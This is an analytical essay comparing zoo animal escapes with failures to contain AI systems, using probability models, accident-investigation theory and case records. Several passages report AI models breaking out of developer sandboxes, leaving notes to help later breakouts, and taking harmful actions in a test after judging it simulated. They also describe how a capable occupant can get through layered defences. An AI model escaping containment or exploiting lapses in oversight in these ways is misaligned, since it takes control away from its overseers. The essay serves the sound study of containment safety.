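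A more hopeful reply is that barriers can improve too. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that the package proxy meant OpenAI's was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. If she is right, the 2026 incidents involved weak barriers, and it is too early to conclude that strong ones will fail. Marchand and colleagues also recommend stronger isolation than ordinary containers provide, citing British government guidance that treats a virtual machine as the bare minimum.

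Defenders can also use the same models, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that defenders using them have already become much better at finding flaws. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) opposes a ban on American models with advanced hacking skills, partly because it would push defenders towards Chinese models.

How much a stronger barrier helps depends on what kind it is. In the model, a one-off improvement that makes breakouts ten times rarer delays the crossover by about 20 months. To hold *B* steady, developers would have to halve the chance of a breakout by an equally able model every six months, for as long as capability kept growing. Cutting a cable removes a route altogether, however good the model is at hacking, but it also removes whatever the connection was used for. OpenAI has said that the stricter controls it introduced after the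 break-in have already slowed its research, and Hobbhahn thinks the slowdown is worth accepting.

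## The view that lapses and ingenuity work together

The two views described so far treat total failures as the sum of those from lapses and those from breakouts. People who hold the third view think carelessness and ingenuity multiply instead, because an open gate lets nothing out unless the occupant finds it. On this view, an escape can't be attributed to just one of them, in the same way that a field's area can't be attributed to just its length or its width.

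### One gate, two animals

Take a gate that keepers leave unlatched one night in 500, and an animal that tries the gate one night in 50. If the animal's timing has nothing to do with the keepers' mistakes, it gets out on

1/500 × 1/50 = 1/25,000

of nights, or about once in 68 years. An animal that tries the gate every night gets out once in 500 nights, or about every 16 months. The staff are equally careful in both cases.

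At a zoo with 100 such gates, keepers would leave a gate unlatched 73 times a year whatever the animals did, but the number of escapes would depend on the animals.

| How often each animal tries its gate | Unlatched gates a year | Escapes a year | Escapes through a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 night in 50 | 73 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 1 night in 10 | 73 | 7.3 | 100% |
| 1 night in 2 | 73 | 36.5 | 100% |
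| Every night | 73 | 73 | 100% |

After each of these escapes, an investigator would find an unlatched gate and attribute the escape to human error. A director who looked only at escapes might conclude that the staff in the last row were 50 times as careless as those in the first.

The example leaves out two advantages of a clever animal. It can time its attempts, perhaps by trying the gate only after a hurried keeper has gone home, so the two chances are no longer independent. It can also exploit more kinds of mistake. If an enclosure has ten possible faults, each present one night in 500, an animal that understands only the gate can get out at most one night in 500, while one that understands all ten faults can get out about one night in 50.

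Multiplication can't explain every escape, though. If staff made no lapses, the product would be zero, yet Ben the Andean bear got out through closed mesh. So this view changes only the earlier model's term for failures from lapses, *L*, which becomes the number of lapses times the chance that the occupant finds and uses each one. Breakouts, *B*, are still added to this.

### Fu Manchu and the furnace-room door

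It can be hard to tell whether an escape was a lapse or a breakout. Fu Manchu was an orangutan at the Henry Doorly Zoo in Omaha, Nebraska. Jerry Stones, who was in charge of the keepers there, described an escape in Radiolab's *Fu Manchu* (2010). One autumn day, keepers told him that the orangutans were in the trees by the elephant building. He found five of them at the top of some elms and got them back to their enclosure. At the bottom of its moat, a metal door that staff always kept locked was open. The animals had gone through it into a furnace room, climbed a ladder to a janitor's closet and pushed open the building's glass doors.

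Stones assumed somebody had gone down into the moat and forgotten to lock up. He told the keepers to be more careful, and they promised it wouldn't happen again. About a week later the orangutans were back in the trees and the same door was open. The keepers insisted they had locked it and never went down there. Stones didn't believe them, and said he would fire someone the next time.

A few days later, he and his staff watched from behind a hill as Fu Manchu fiddled with the lock until the door popped open. Stones admitted that the keepers had been right. He found small sticks in the enclosure, guessed that Fu Manchu was using them to pry the door open, and ordered a daily search before the animals went out. A week or two later, the animals escaped again. As Stones moved them back through the building, he saw a glint at the corner of Fu Manchu's mouth. He found a wire inside the lower lip,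 about four inches long, bent into a horseshoe shape and worn shiny. Fu Manchu had been sliding it between the door and the frame, hooking it around the latch and pulling the latch back.

Accounts of the case differ in detail. Stones dates it to late 1966 or 1967. Neme, in *Orangutan Houdini Author's Note*, puts the first of these escapes in October 1968 and admits that some details of the retelling are guesses. In Omaha Magazine's *Monkeying Around* (2016), the head keeper notices the wire as Fu Manchu heads for the door. But the magazine agrees with Stones that people at first wrongly blamed "human error".

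The right label is less clear. Once Stones had seen Fu Manchu at the lock, the escapes looked like breakouts. But Neme reports that Fu Manchu had already opened a chain-link fence and twisted off padlocks, and that staff had responded with heavier padlocks under steel plates. People who knew that had some reason to doubt that an ordinary lock would secure a door he could reach, so on a strict reading the door was a mismeasured barrier. The last escape fits that description even better, because by then Stones had watched him open the door and was relying on a search for tools. On that reading, "human error" would be correct after all, but the error would be that of whoever chose the lock, not of the keepers whose jobs Stones had threatened.

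The truth came out because the same door kept opening, the keepers kept denying they had left it open, and people finally hid and watched. A keeper at San Diego Zoo similarly dressed as a visitor and hid behind rocks to learn how another orangutan was getting out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Keeper Uses Gorilla Tactics to Nab an Ape Escape Artist*. If Fu Manchu had escaped only once, his case would probably have stayed on record as a lapse. The primatologist Rob Shumaker told Radiolab that the story can't prove deliberate deception, although he had no doubt of it, partly because Fu Manchu timed his escapes for when nobody was around. When an animal does that, investigators find an open door and have no witness to how it was opened.

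Errors of this kind could change the statistics considerably. The imaginary register described earlier listed 90 procedural failures and 10 breakouts. If its compilers had mistaken half of all breakouts for lapses, the true number of breakouts would be 20, and if they had mistaken two-thirds, it would be 30. The error would also be worst for the cleverest animals, which matter most in a comparison with AI.

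The consequences of a real lapse also depend on the species. Neme cites the primatologist Benjamin Beck, who says that a gorilla ignores a screwdriver left in its cage, while a chimpanzee uses it for everything except its proper purpose. An orangutan notices it at once, pretends not to, and takes the cage apart at night. Beck's comparison is a generalisation without rates, but it describes the factor that varies in the gate example.

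### Where an inquiry stops

Stones's first inquiry ended when he reached a person who could have made a mistake. Safety researchers have long complained that official inquiries do the same. Investigators trace an accident back event by event and have to stop somewhere. Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the stopping point is largely arbitrary. Investigators may stop at an event because it is familiar, because somebody broke a rule there, because they know how to correct it, or because blaming it is politically acceptable. An operator's action is an especially convenient place to stop, since it is difficult to trace causes back through a person.

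One of Leveson's examples also concerns a door. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 airliner over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor gave way, taking the control cables with it, but the pilot managed to land. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had shut the door, even though the door could look properly closed when it wasn't. Government investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design, but the company settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing the door. In March 1974, a cargo door opened on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

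People often say that pilots cause 70% to 80% of aircraft accidents. Leveson thinks such figures may be biased, because the less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to blame the operator. The US Air Force blamed pilots for most of its crashes after the Second World War. According to Leveson, it took design seriously as a cause only when it began to develop ballistic missiles, which had no pilots and repeatedly exploded. If zoos and journalists also tend to blame staff when they know little about an escape, a collection of brief news reports will overstate the share of escapes that are lapses.

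Sidney Dekker, who writes about accident investigation, goes further and defines a root cause as "simply the place where you stop looking any further" in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*. He argues that accidents in well-defended systems need several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". An escape through an unlatched gate fits this description, because it takes both the unlatched gate and an animal that tries it. Dekker wants investigators to treat human error as the start of an inquiry. His model is the psychologist Paul Fitts, who examined 460 cases of "pilot error" in the 1940s. In a large part of them, according to *The New View of Human Error*, pilots had confused the flap handle with the landing gear handle. The two handles were next to each other and typically looked and felt the same, as Dekker notes in *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47*.

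Dekker doesn't think shifting the blame to managers completes an investigation either, and he includes "managerial deficiencies" among the labels that can end an inquiry too early. By his standard, "human oversight", Irregular's explanation for its cases in 2026, is where an investigation should begin.

### Holes that line up, and occupants that look for them

The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how small faults combine. His *Human error* (2000) distinguishes *active failures*, the slips and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system, from *latent conditions*, the weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures built into it. Forgetting to fasten a latch is an active failure, while latent conditions include a latch that looks shut when it is open and a rota that leaves one keeper with too many gates. Reason pictures each layer of defence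 as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices line up.

Reason recommends concentrating on latent conditions because people can find and correct them before an accident, whereas the next slip is hard to foresee. The gate example offers another reason. A forgotten latch leaves the gate open for one night, but a worn latch that no longer catches stays faulty until somebody notices. Over 30 nights, even the animal that tries its gate only one night in 50 has a 45% chance of finding the fault.

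The metaphor fits medicine, Reason's main subject, better than it fits containment. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains, the holes open and close at random, and the hazard reaches the patient when they happen to align. Unlike a drug overdose, many occupants look for holes, and this can make layered defences fail far more often than chance alignment would predict. If three barriers each fail independently one night in 100, all three fail together once in a million nights, or about once in 2,700 years. But if the occupant can pass the first barrier, stay hidden and wait for the next one to fail, it needs only about 300 nights to get through all three. Keepers would soon notice a gorilla waiting between two gates, but a foothold in a computer network is easier to miss. The notes that OpenAI's models left for later breakouts could have served the same purpose as such a foothold.

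The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that finding faults in advance would be enough. His *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* examines the 1979 accident at the American nuclear plant, in which a relief valve failed and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor's maker blamed the operators for mishandling a single broken part. Perrow found several equipment failures and a major design error, and noted that the operators had done what some experts had earlier recommended. Operators at an Ohio plant had also cut back the cooling water in 1977, but that reactor was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they found the faulty valve before the core was damaged. An engineer then wrote a memo warning about the mistake, but the maker sent it to other plants only after Three Mile Island.

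Perrow calls a system *tightly coupled* if a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to the others. When such a system is also complex, faults interact in ways nobody can understand in time, and he concludes that some accidents are bound to happen however good the staff are. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his later verdict on the plant that "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

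Perrow also explains why owners rarely accept such a verdict. They most want to call an accident "unique", a freak event for which nobody is liable. Failing that, they prefer to call it "discrete", meaning that one thing went wrong and they have fixed it. A zoo that describes an escaped ape as a Houdini is claiming something close to a unique accident, while one that retrains a keeper is claiming a discrete one. So zoos can wrongly blame either ingenuity or a lapse, and their choice may depend on which explanation is cheaper for them.

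All four writers think that blaming the last person who handled the door explains very little, but they disagree about how much anyone can do to prevent accidents. Reason is fairly hopeful, and cites "high reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control as models for running hazardous operations safely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that these operations are safe because their designers kept the parts loosely linked and because the technology is stable and well understood. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and leave enough room between aircraft to correct a mistake. Developers of advanced AI work with technology that is neither stable nor well understood, so they have less to learn from these examples than Reason's readers in hospitals might.

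Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because he considers only one remedy, redundancy, meaning extra safety devices and back-up procedures. Safety devices can themselves cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a reactor in Michigan for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Jason Keirstead proposed a remedy of this kind when he suggested doing without the live connection in OpenAI's sandbox.

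Accident researchers also disagree about counting failures. Reason sorts failures into two kinds and holds that nearly all accidents combine them. Leveson objects to explaining accidents as chains of events, and *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* places Reason's Swiss cheese model in that category. She argues that the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed at least 2,000 people in 1984, was in such poor condition that if one slip hadn't caused a disaster, another would have. Dekker rejects any statistics that separate human failure from system failure, because he thinks the distinction disappears once investigators dig deep enough. If he is right, a table that divides escapes into lapses and breakouts is misconceived, however carefully its compilers check each case.

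### Does a view that fits every incident help anyone choose?

One objection to Dekker's position is that it doesn't tell anyone what to fix. If every escape results from a human mistake, a flawed design and a resourceful occupant together, the theory fits every incident. Dekker himself warns that the word "causal" becomes meaningless if investigators apply it to too many things. Yet he praises the inquiry into a 1989 airliner crash at Dryden, Canada, which named no probable cause. The inquiry made 191 recommendations on subjects as remote as corporate mergers, and a security team with only an hour to spare couldn't do much with a list like that.

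The gate example is more useful because it gives us a testable prediction. As occupants become more capable, more of them should escape through lapses, even if staff make no more mistakes than before. The argument that people have many chances to err doesn't imply this increase, and people who expect breakouts to become the main means of escape expect the increase to be in escapes through sound barriers instead.

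In the simplest version of the additive model, halving the number of lapses prevents the same number of failures however able the occupant is, but in the gate example it prevents fewer than one escape a year among the least persistent animals and more than 36 among the most persistent. Ordinary care therefore becomes more valuable as occupants become more able, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion that managers will gain less and less from it. Halving the chance that an occupant exploits a lapse would work equally well, so a team can start with whichever factor is easier to reduce.

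Training may be able to reduce the occupant's factor for AI. In its revised account, Anthropic attributes its incidents to the models' conduct as well as the network setting, and it has since built a simulated test with a similar misconfiguration. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results carry over to real systems, partly because the models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But all three models faced the same lapse and the newer ones exploited it less, so an occupant's disposition evidently matters as well as its ability. The prediction of more escapes therefore holds only if models that get better at finding mistakes remain as willing to exploit them.

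To test that prediction, a zoo or an AI company would have to record every lapse it found, including those that didn't lead to an escape, such as a gate found unlatched in the morning with the animal asleep inside. Reason argues for collecting near misses because they reveal the situations in which people keep making the same mistake. They would also make it possible to calculate the number of escapes per lapse. If that number rose over the years, occupants would be getting better at using mistakes. If it stayed level while escapes increased, the staff would be making more mistakes. A list of escapes alone can't distinguish the two, because it leaves out the lapses that no animal or AI used.

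## What zoo escape records show, and how far they can be trusted

Outsiders learn about zoo escapes from accounts of single cases and from counts based on news reports or a zoo's own files. The accounts are more useful for finding causes, because somebody usually examined the door or wall afterward to work out what had happened.

### Doors left open

Kumbuka, the London gorilla, came in for his dinner at about 5.10pm on 13 October 2016. He then walked out of his unlocked den into the service corridor, where a keeper was working. The keeper backed away while talking to him in the usual light-hearted tone. Other staff contained and tranquilised Kumbuka, and he was back with his family within two hours. ZSL found no broken locks and judged the dens sound, so this was almost certainly a lapse. It published these findings after the first part of its investigation, before it had worked out why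 an experienced keeper made a mistake with the doors.

In November 2013, a Grevy's zebra named Gumu seriously injured a keeper at the Smithsonian's National Zoo in Washington after going through an unlocked stall gate into a holding yard, according to Claims Journal's *Zebra Attack at Washington D.C. Zoo Blamed on Human Error* (2013). NBC Washington reported that investigators found no mechanical failure but could not tell why the gates and doors were open. Two months before the attack, a zoo committee had called organisation and accountability in that part of the zoo "severely lacking". The investigators' recommendations, listed in the Smithsonian Office of the Inspector General's *National Zoological Park* (2016), included a study of whether the zoo had enough keepers and supervisors for its animals. The open gate can fairly be called "human error", but the investigators evidently thought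 the keepers' workload needed attention too.

Kumbuka and Gumu each got through an inner door and reached a keeper. Neither reached visitors, so some people would not call either event an escape. A register might therefore leave both out, even though the inner door was the one protecting the keeper.

A lioness got out of her enclosure at Dallas Zoo, and in 2014 a federal inspector blamed "keeper error", according to CBS News' *Texas zoo inspections reveal incidents involving animal treatment, escapes, deaths*. We can't tell from that phrase whether the keeper forgot a lock, misjudged where the lioness was or followed a bad procedure. After a chimpanzee and a spider monkey escaped at the same zoo in 2011, the inspector told managers to re-evaluate staffing, training and supervision for the great apes.

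Some escapes have an obvious human cause and take little ingenuity from the animals. According to Security Management, in October 1935 Charles Selner laid a plank across the moat of a monkey enclosure on Long Island, crossed it to clean and forgot to pull it over after him. About 150 rhesus monkeys escaped across it, and some of them stopped a train. Freedom for Animals, which campaigns against zoos, describes a snow leopard that got out at Dudley Zoo in 2018 after a keeper left a gate open.

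### A wall that nobody had measured

The wall at San Francisco Zoo is the clearest case of a mismeasured barrier, because the zoo itself had the wrong height. The wall was about four feet lower than the Association of Zoos and Aquariums (AZA), the American accrediting body, recommended. Accounts differ on what the zoo first said. HeraldNet's *Wall around killer tiger's enclosure didn't meet height standard* gives the director's figure as 18 feet, but Fagan, Vega and Rubenstein (2007), in *S.F. zoo attack; facility below standard*, put the true height at 7½ feet less than officials first reported, which implies that the first figure was 20 feet. They counted at least five different sets of measurements from the zoo in two days. The director told them that the figures on file were wrong and that staff had measured the exhibit only that day, two days after the tiger killed a visitor.

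It is harder to say whether the wall was obviously too low. An AZA spokesman told Fagan and colleagues that the association's only absolute requirement was that the animals not be able to get out, which a wall meets until an animal gets over it. The American Sanctuary Association, a smaller body, had in the past recommended 12-foot fences, according to HeraldNet's *How high can tigers jump?*, and San Francisco's wall was 12 feet 5 inches high. John Seidensticker, a tiger specialist at the National Zoo, doubted that a tiger could jump that high even after he learned the true figure. He had not seen the enclosure, and he said in The Vindicator's *Zoo wall lower than recommended* that much depended on whether a tiger could climb the surface. The wall dated from 1940, and its record arguably gave the zoo reasonable grounds to trust it.

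The zoo may have had a warning, though. Mark Geragos, the lawyer for the two surviving victims, said a former employee had described a tiger perching on top of the wall sometime in the previous five years, until staff coaxed it back. The Los Angeles Times reported the allegation, but Geragos did not name the employee, and he had an obvious interest in showing that the zoo was negligent. If the story is true, the zoo had good evidence that the wall was too low and left it as it was.

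Visitors may also have contributed. Police found a shoeprint on the railing and had not ruled out that the tiger pulled herself up by somebody's dangling arm or leg. The director said police had ruled out an open door. The escape therefore has some features of a mismeasured barrier and of a breakout, and possibly of outside help. Which of these a register listed would depend on whose account its compiler believed.

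Coyne, a law student, quotes a Zoo Miami registrar in *Orcas, and Tigers, and Painted Dogs, Oh My!* to explain how such a wall could pass inspection. The registrar pointed out that the federal Animal Welfare Act concerns the animals' welfare and sets no species-specific standards for enclosures. However, the regulator later issued guidance on fence heights for lions and tigers.

In June 2013, a red panda named Rusty escaped from the same Washington zoo as Gumu and reached a nearby neighbourhood. Federal inspectors told the zoo to make sure the enclosure was designed and maintained to prevent escapes. The zoo planned to check and repair the electrified wires, add barriers and trim the surrounding trees and bamboo. The escape was a lapse in upkeep if a branch had grown within reach or a wire had failed, but mismeasurement if the barriers had never suited a climbing animal. The planned measures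 address both possibilities, so they don't show which one occurred.

### Animals that beat the barrier

Soon after the Philadelphia Zoo's primate exhibit opened in 1999, an orangutan named Mango got onto its roof by climbing a vertical ledge, pressing on it with his fingertips. A keeper saw the whole climb by chance, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Beyond bars* (2008) remarks that nobody would have believed it otherwise. The zoo has since bevelled the ledge. Without that keeper, staff would have found him on the roof with no obvious route up, and might well have suspected a door first, as investigators in Omaha had mistakenly done with Fu Manchu.

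The other clear breakout was by Ben, the Saint Louis bear who pulled a steel cable loose. After his second escape, the zoo stopped trying to improve the mesh and sent him to Gladys Porter Zoo in Texas, where his enclosure has a moat. The move changed the kind of barrier as well as its strength, so his skill with cables no longer helped him.

Equipment failures are harder to classify. At Taronga Zoo in Sydney, a lion and four cubs squeezed under their fence early one morning in November 2022. Engineers' preliminary advice was that clamps joining the fence's wire cables had failed and let a cable unravel, after which the lions made a gap. The escape was a lapse if a competent inspection would have found the clamps failing, a mismeasured barrier if the clamps were never strong enough for lions, and a breakout if the lions broke sound clamps by pulling. The bobcat Ollie vanished from the National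 Zoo in January 2017, probably through a hole in the mesh of her enclosure, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ollie the bobcat is safely returned*. Nobody can classify her escape without knowing how long the hole had been there and what made it.

Two other cases had little to do with keepers' doors or animals' skill. In early 2023, somebody damaged property at Dallas Zoo and stole endangered animals. Ed Hansen, head of the American Association of Zookeepers, told CBS that zoo inspections don't cover such "malicious acts". In September 2023, a storm flooded the pool of a sea lion named Sally at Central Park Zoo, and she swam out, then swam back as the water fell. The flood fits none of the four causes, unless one thinks the zoo should have built for it.

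### What people have counted

*75 percent of Spanish zoos at risk of exotic animals escaping* (2010) reported the largest inspection of enclosures in this literature, carried out by María Fàbregas and two colleagues. They judged 221 of 1,568 enclosures (14%) at 63 Spanish zoos insecure, and three-quarters of the zoos had at least one insecure enclosure. In 71% of the insecure enclosures, the animals could have got through or over the barrier. In the rest, a visitor could have released them or taken them out.

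About 157 enclosures, or 10% of the total, therefore had a barrier that the animals inside might have been able to get past. The earlier comparison between doors and walls assumed a 1% chance that designers had misjudged a wall. At 10%, the risk from the door would take about 53 days to overtake the risk from the wall, up from five. The door would still become the greater risk fairly soon, but the survey gives less reason to assume that a finished enclosure is sound.

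Fàbregas and colleagues assessed the potential for escape and did not count escapes, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that 10% of animals were about to escape. Some of the weak barriers may once have been sound and fallen into disrepair, which would make them lapses. Birds were the group most often in insecure housing, while species that could endanger the public usually had secure housing. The secure housing of dangerous species fits the argument that a low rate of breakouts among them partly reflects how carefully zoos build for them.

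Counts of actual escapes are less informative about causes. Born Free USA, an animal advocacy organisation, keeps a widely used database of incidents with exotic animals. Its entry for Ollie, *Exotic Incident #2871*, has fields for the date, facility, species and category ("Escape of animal"), but none for the cause. The summary includes her name, her age and her recapture by keepers two days later, but omits the hole in the mesh. The database also mixes zoo escapes with attacks and with incidents involving travelling shows and pets. One entry from 1990 records that a 15-foot python had got loose for the third time in a year and that the sheriff's office hoped to recover its costs, but it doesn't explain how the snake kept getting out.

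The *Washington Post* analysis that found 134 escapes is similarly hard to use. BBC Science Focus describes it as covering 130 years of news reports, while the statistics site FlowingData describes a *Post* article on escapes since 1990, based on Born Free USA's data. If both refer to the same count, the yearly rate depends on which period is right. It would be about one escape a year over 130 years, or nearly four a year since 1990. The published breakdown is by kind of animal, with 17 escapes by monkeys and apes, 16 by cats, 15 by cattle and their relatives, and 14 by birds. The Washington Post's *Why Humans are Fascinated by Zoo Animal Escapes* (2025) opens with the question of why some escaped animals do so well outside, rather than how they got out.

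The AZA's spokesman told the Monitor in 2017 that escapes happened about five times a year. The association represented 213 facilities, so that is one escape per facility every 43 years. Zoos' own files suggest that escapes are more common. The National Zoo released its internal list of escapes under the Freedom of Information Act, and Vice's *Here's All the Animals That Escaped From the National Zoo* describes most of the incidents as birds slipping through the bars before staff netted them. TNT Magazine's *Dozens of animals escape from Melbourne zoos, reports reveals* says internal reports from Melbourne's zoos listed 78 escaped animals over a period that began in January 2010, 12 of which staff never recovered. At the AZA's rate, its 213 American members together would take more than 15 years to reach 78 escapes. The sources probably define escapes differently, because a spokesman asked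 about a missing bobcat is unlikely to count a small bird that briefly leaves its enclosure.

The National Zoo's list comes closest to the evidence needed here, because it gives causes for some escapes. A red panda followed a keeper through a door in November 2017. A green tree monitor jumped out of its cage while staff were tending to it, hid behind a shelf and was back within five minutes. A tenrec, a small hedgehog-like mammal, disappeared in 2015, and an intensive search, including of a pipe to the basement, found neither the animal nor an explanation.

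If Vice's summary is accurate, the list weakens the claim that most escapes are lapses. A bird that fits between the bars escapes through a mismeasured barrier, which is closed and in good repair but has bars too far apart. People would still be responsible for nearly all of the escapes, but better locking would prevent few of them. However, a journalist's one-line description is weak evidence, and some of those birds may have flown out past a keeper.

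### Is there a dataset that records causes?

No published dataset of zoo escapes appears to code the cause of each escape consistently. In *Escaping captivity* (2015), Cassey and Hogg used Australian zoo records from 1870 to 2010, but they were studying the risk that escaped species become invasive. They reported which animals got out and how many came back. According to *Up to Standard?*, a study of British zoo inspections, researchers have not thoroughly examined how well British zoos comply with the rules on preventing escapes.

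The nearest equivalent concerns pet birds in Japan. *An Influx of Non-Native Bird Species into the Natural Environment* collected 10,395 online posts in which people described how a bird had escaped. Words for windows, doors, balconies and entrances made up 27% of appearances among the 20 most common words, and words for opening, cleaning and carelessness were also frequent. These word counts are weaker evidence for lapses than they seem, because one post could add several words to the total, and "window" appears whether the owner left it open or the bird pushed it. Living rooms are also a poor model for zoo enclosures because they aren't built to contain animals.

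The claim that most zoo escapes are lapses therefore rests on individual cases and expert judgement. It may well be true, since the experts have seen many more lapses, such as unlocked gates, than journalists have, and the mechanism behind the claim is plausible. But nobody can give a trustworthy percentage, which is usually what people who apply the claim to AI want from it.

### Why the missing cases matter

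Missing records distort the picture when they differ from the ones that survive, and escapes reported in the news clearly differ from the rest. Birds account for about 10% of the *Post*'s escapes but almost half of those in the Australian records. The two sets come from different countries and periods, and the *Post* counted only animals that left the grounds, so some of the gap may not come from news selection. Much of it probably does, because editors are more likely to report a zebra loose for eight days in Tennessee than an escaped starling.

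News coverage could make lapses seem either more or less common, relative to breakouts, than they are. Reporters like clever animals, so an ape that picks a lock is more likely to be reported than one that finds the door open. They also like danger, which favours stories about big cats. Zoos keep big cats behind strong barriers with several doors, so lapses should cause a larger share of big cat escapes. No one can correct for these two effects without knowing the size of each.

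Official records in the United States don't fill the gap, because the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) does not require exhibitors to report escapes. APHIS licenses anyone who exhibits animals such as lions or bears, and it had 2,245 licensed exhibitors in December 2019, more than ten times the number of AZA members. Auditors found in 2010 that animals had escaped without APHIS knowing, and recommended a rule requiring exhibitors to report every escape or attack involving a dangerous animal.

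APHIS agreed, and completed an economic analysis of the change in January 2014. It did nothing more until March 2019, when officials decided that the change would need a new plan if the agency still wanted it. They recorded that decision only in an email. USDA Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up to Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service's Controls Over Licensing* (2021) recounts this history and explains that inspectors who know how an animal got out can look for the same flaw elsewhere. APHIS returned to the subject in January 2023 with *Wild and Exotic Animal Handling, Training of Personnel Involved With Public Handling* (2023). Harvard Law School's response to the consultation quotes a question about whether exhibitors should have to file a written report after an escape.

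Near misses are even harder to find. If a tiger did once sit on top of the San Francisco wall, the public heard about it only because a later tiger killed someone and a lawyer looked for earlier incidents. An unlocked gate leaves even less trace if a keeper finds it before an animal does. A rough calculation by Robert Young, a zoologist at the University of Salford, suggests how many near misses there could be. Defending London Zoo in 2016, Young counted one enclosure-day for each day that an enclosure has to hold. Young assumed 10,000 zoos worldwide with about 100 enclosures each, which gives 365 million enclosure-days a year. The published article has 3.65 million, apparently because of a multiplication error.

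The same assumption gives the AZA's 213 facilities about 7.8 million enclosure-days a year. Five escapes a year would then be one per 1.6 million enclosure-days. If keepers opened a door at each enclosure 20 times a day, there would be about 155 million openings a year. Leaving one in 10,000 unlocked would mean about 15,500 unlocked doors, and one in a million would mean 155. On those figures, at most one unlocked door in 30 leads to an escape that the association counts, and the true figure could be far lower. Nobody has a count of openings to replace these guesses. Nor does anyone count how often a bear pulls at its mesh or an orangutan tests a ledge, so the rate of breakouts per attempt is also unknown.

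Zoos also do much of the investigating themselves. On the day after Kumbuka's escape, London Zoo called it a "minor incident" and could not yet say precisely how he had got loose. Animal rights groups asked for an independent investigation, according to DW's *Uncaged! When animals escape their zoos*, and Born Free (2016), a campaigning charity, accused the zoo of downplaying the escape. In its eventual account, the zoo was frank about the doors. It also concluded that the enclosure itself was fit for purpose and argued against automatic locks, which it thought would add mechanical failures and breed complacency. Both conclusions may be correct, but they were also the cheaper ones for the zoo, which held most of the evidence.

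Campaigners have the opposite incentive. They oppose keeping animals in zoos, so they gain from presenting each escape as negligence. Born Free's sister organisation in the United States also maintains the database that much of the counting depends on. In this case the zoo and its critics agreed about the doors, but each had its own reasons to emphasise human error. Their agreement would be more reassuring if either had something to gain from finding a breakout.

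Outside scrutiny is possible but slow. Coyne reports that APHIS removed its inspection records from its website in February 2017, and that requests for them could take years. At the National Zoo, the Smithsonian's auditors had to compile their own list of 51 recommendations from five reports because the zoo had no central system for tracking them.

### Thirteen escapes counted twice

Even complete records would leave a problem if each event could have only one label. The table labels thirteen of the escapes described so far in two ways, leaving out the Dallas thefts and the flood. The first column treats doubtful cases as lapses or mismeasurement. The second credits them to the animal where that is defensible, and doesn't count an animal that only passed an inner door.

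| Escape | Reading that favours human error | Reading that favours the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Long Island monkeys, 1935 | Lapse | Lapse |
| Mango, Philadelphia, about 1999 | Breakout | Breakout |
| Evelyn, Los Angeles, early 2000s | Mismeasured barrier | Breakout |
| Tiger, San Francisco, 2007 | Mismeasured barrier | Mismeasured barrier |
| Rusty, Washington, 2013 | Lapse | Mismeasured barrier |
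| Gumu, Washington, 2013 | Lapse | Not an escape |
| Lioness, Dallas, 2014 | Lapse | Lapse |
| Kumbuka, London, 2016 | Lapse | Not an escape |
| Ollie, Washington, 2017 | Lapse | Breakout |
| Snow leopard, Dudley, 2018 | Lapse | Lapse |
| Lions, Sydney, 2022 | Lapse | Breakout |
| Ben, Saint Louis, first escape, 2023 | Breakout | Breakout |
| Ben, Saint Louis, second escape, 2023 | Mismeasured barrier | Breakout |

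On the first reading, 8 of the 13 cases (62%) are lapses and 2 (15%) are breakouts. The second reading uses the same facts about the animals, but two cases drop out because of the definition of an escape, and five get a different label. Of the remaining 11, 3 (27%) are lapses and 6 (55%) are breakouts.

Small changes in what is counted also shift the percentages. Dropping only Gumu and Kumbuka from the first reading cuts the share of lapses from 62% to 55%. Evelyn appears once in the table, although she escaped at least four times, once using a vine to cross the moat. Counting four escapes for her would raise the share of breakouts on the second reading to 9 of 14, or 64%.

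Journalists or inspectors chose these thirteen cases because they seemed worth writing up, so we couldn't generalize to other zoos even from their true shares. It is also unlikely that every doubtful case belongs in the same category. A larger register with more routine escapes would give more stable shares, but only if most of its entries were as clear as Selner's plank. The doubtful cases here mostly involve mesh, wires and fittings, where a hole looks the same whether wear, poor design or the animal caused it.

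### What record would settle the matter

To settle the question, zoos would need a register that starts before any animal escapes. Staff and independent inspectors already look for fallen trees and loose hinges, according to Science News Explores' *The other side of the zoo fence*. If they recorded the height of each wall, the condition of each fitting and the date of the last check, investigators could tell a clamp that had been failing for months from one that broke under a lion's weight. Zoos would also have to log lapses that no animal used and escape attempts, such as a bear working at a cable.

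Inspectors could count unlocked doors themselves, without waiting for zoos to report them. APHIS inspectors made more than 2,800 inspections of exhibitors in the 2019 financial year, and their routine visits are unannounced. If they tried 20 doors on each visit, they would test about 56,000 a year. If staff left a door unlocked after one opening in 10,000, and each mistake lasted until the next opening, inspectors would find five or six unlocked doors a year. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the count would distinguish a rate of one in 1,000, which would produce about 56, from one in 100,000, which would usually produce one or none.

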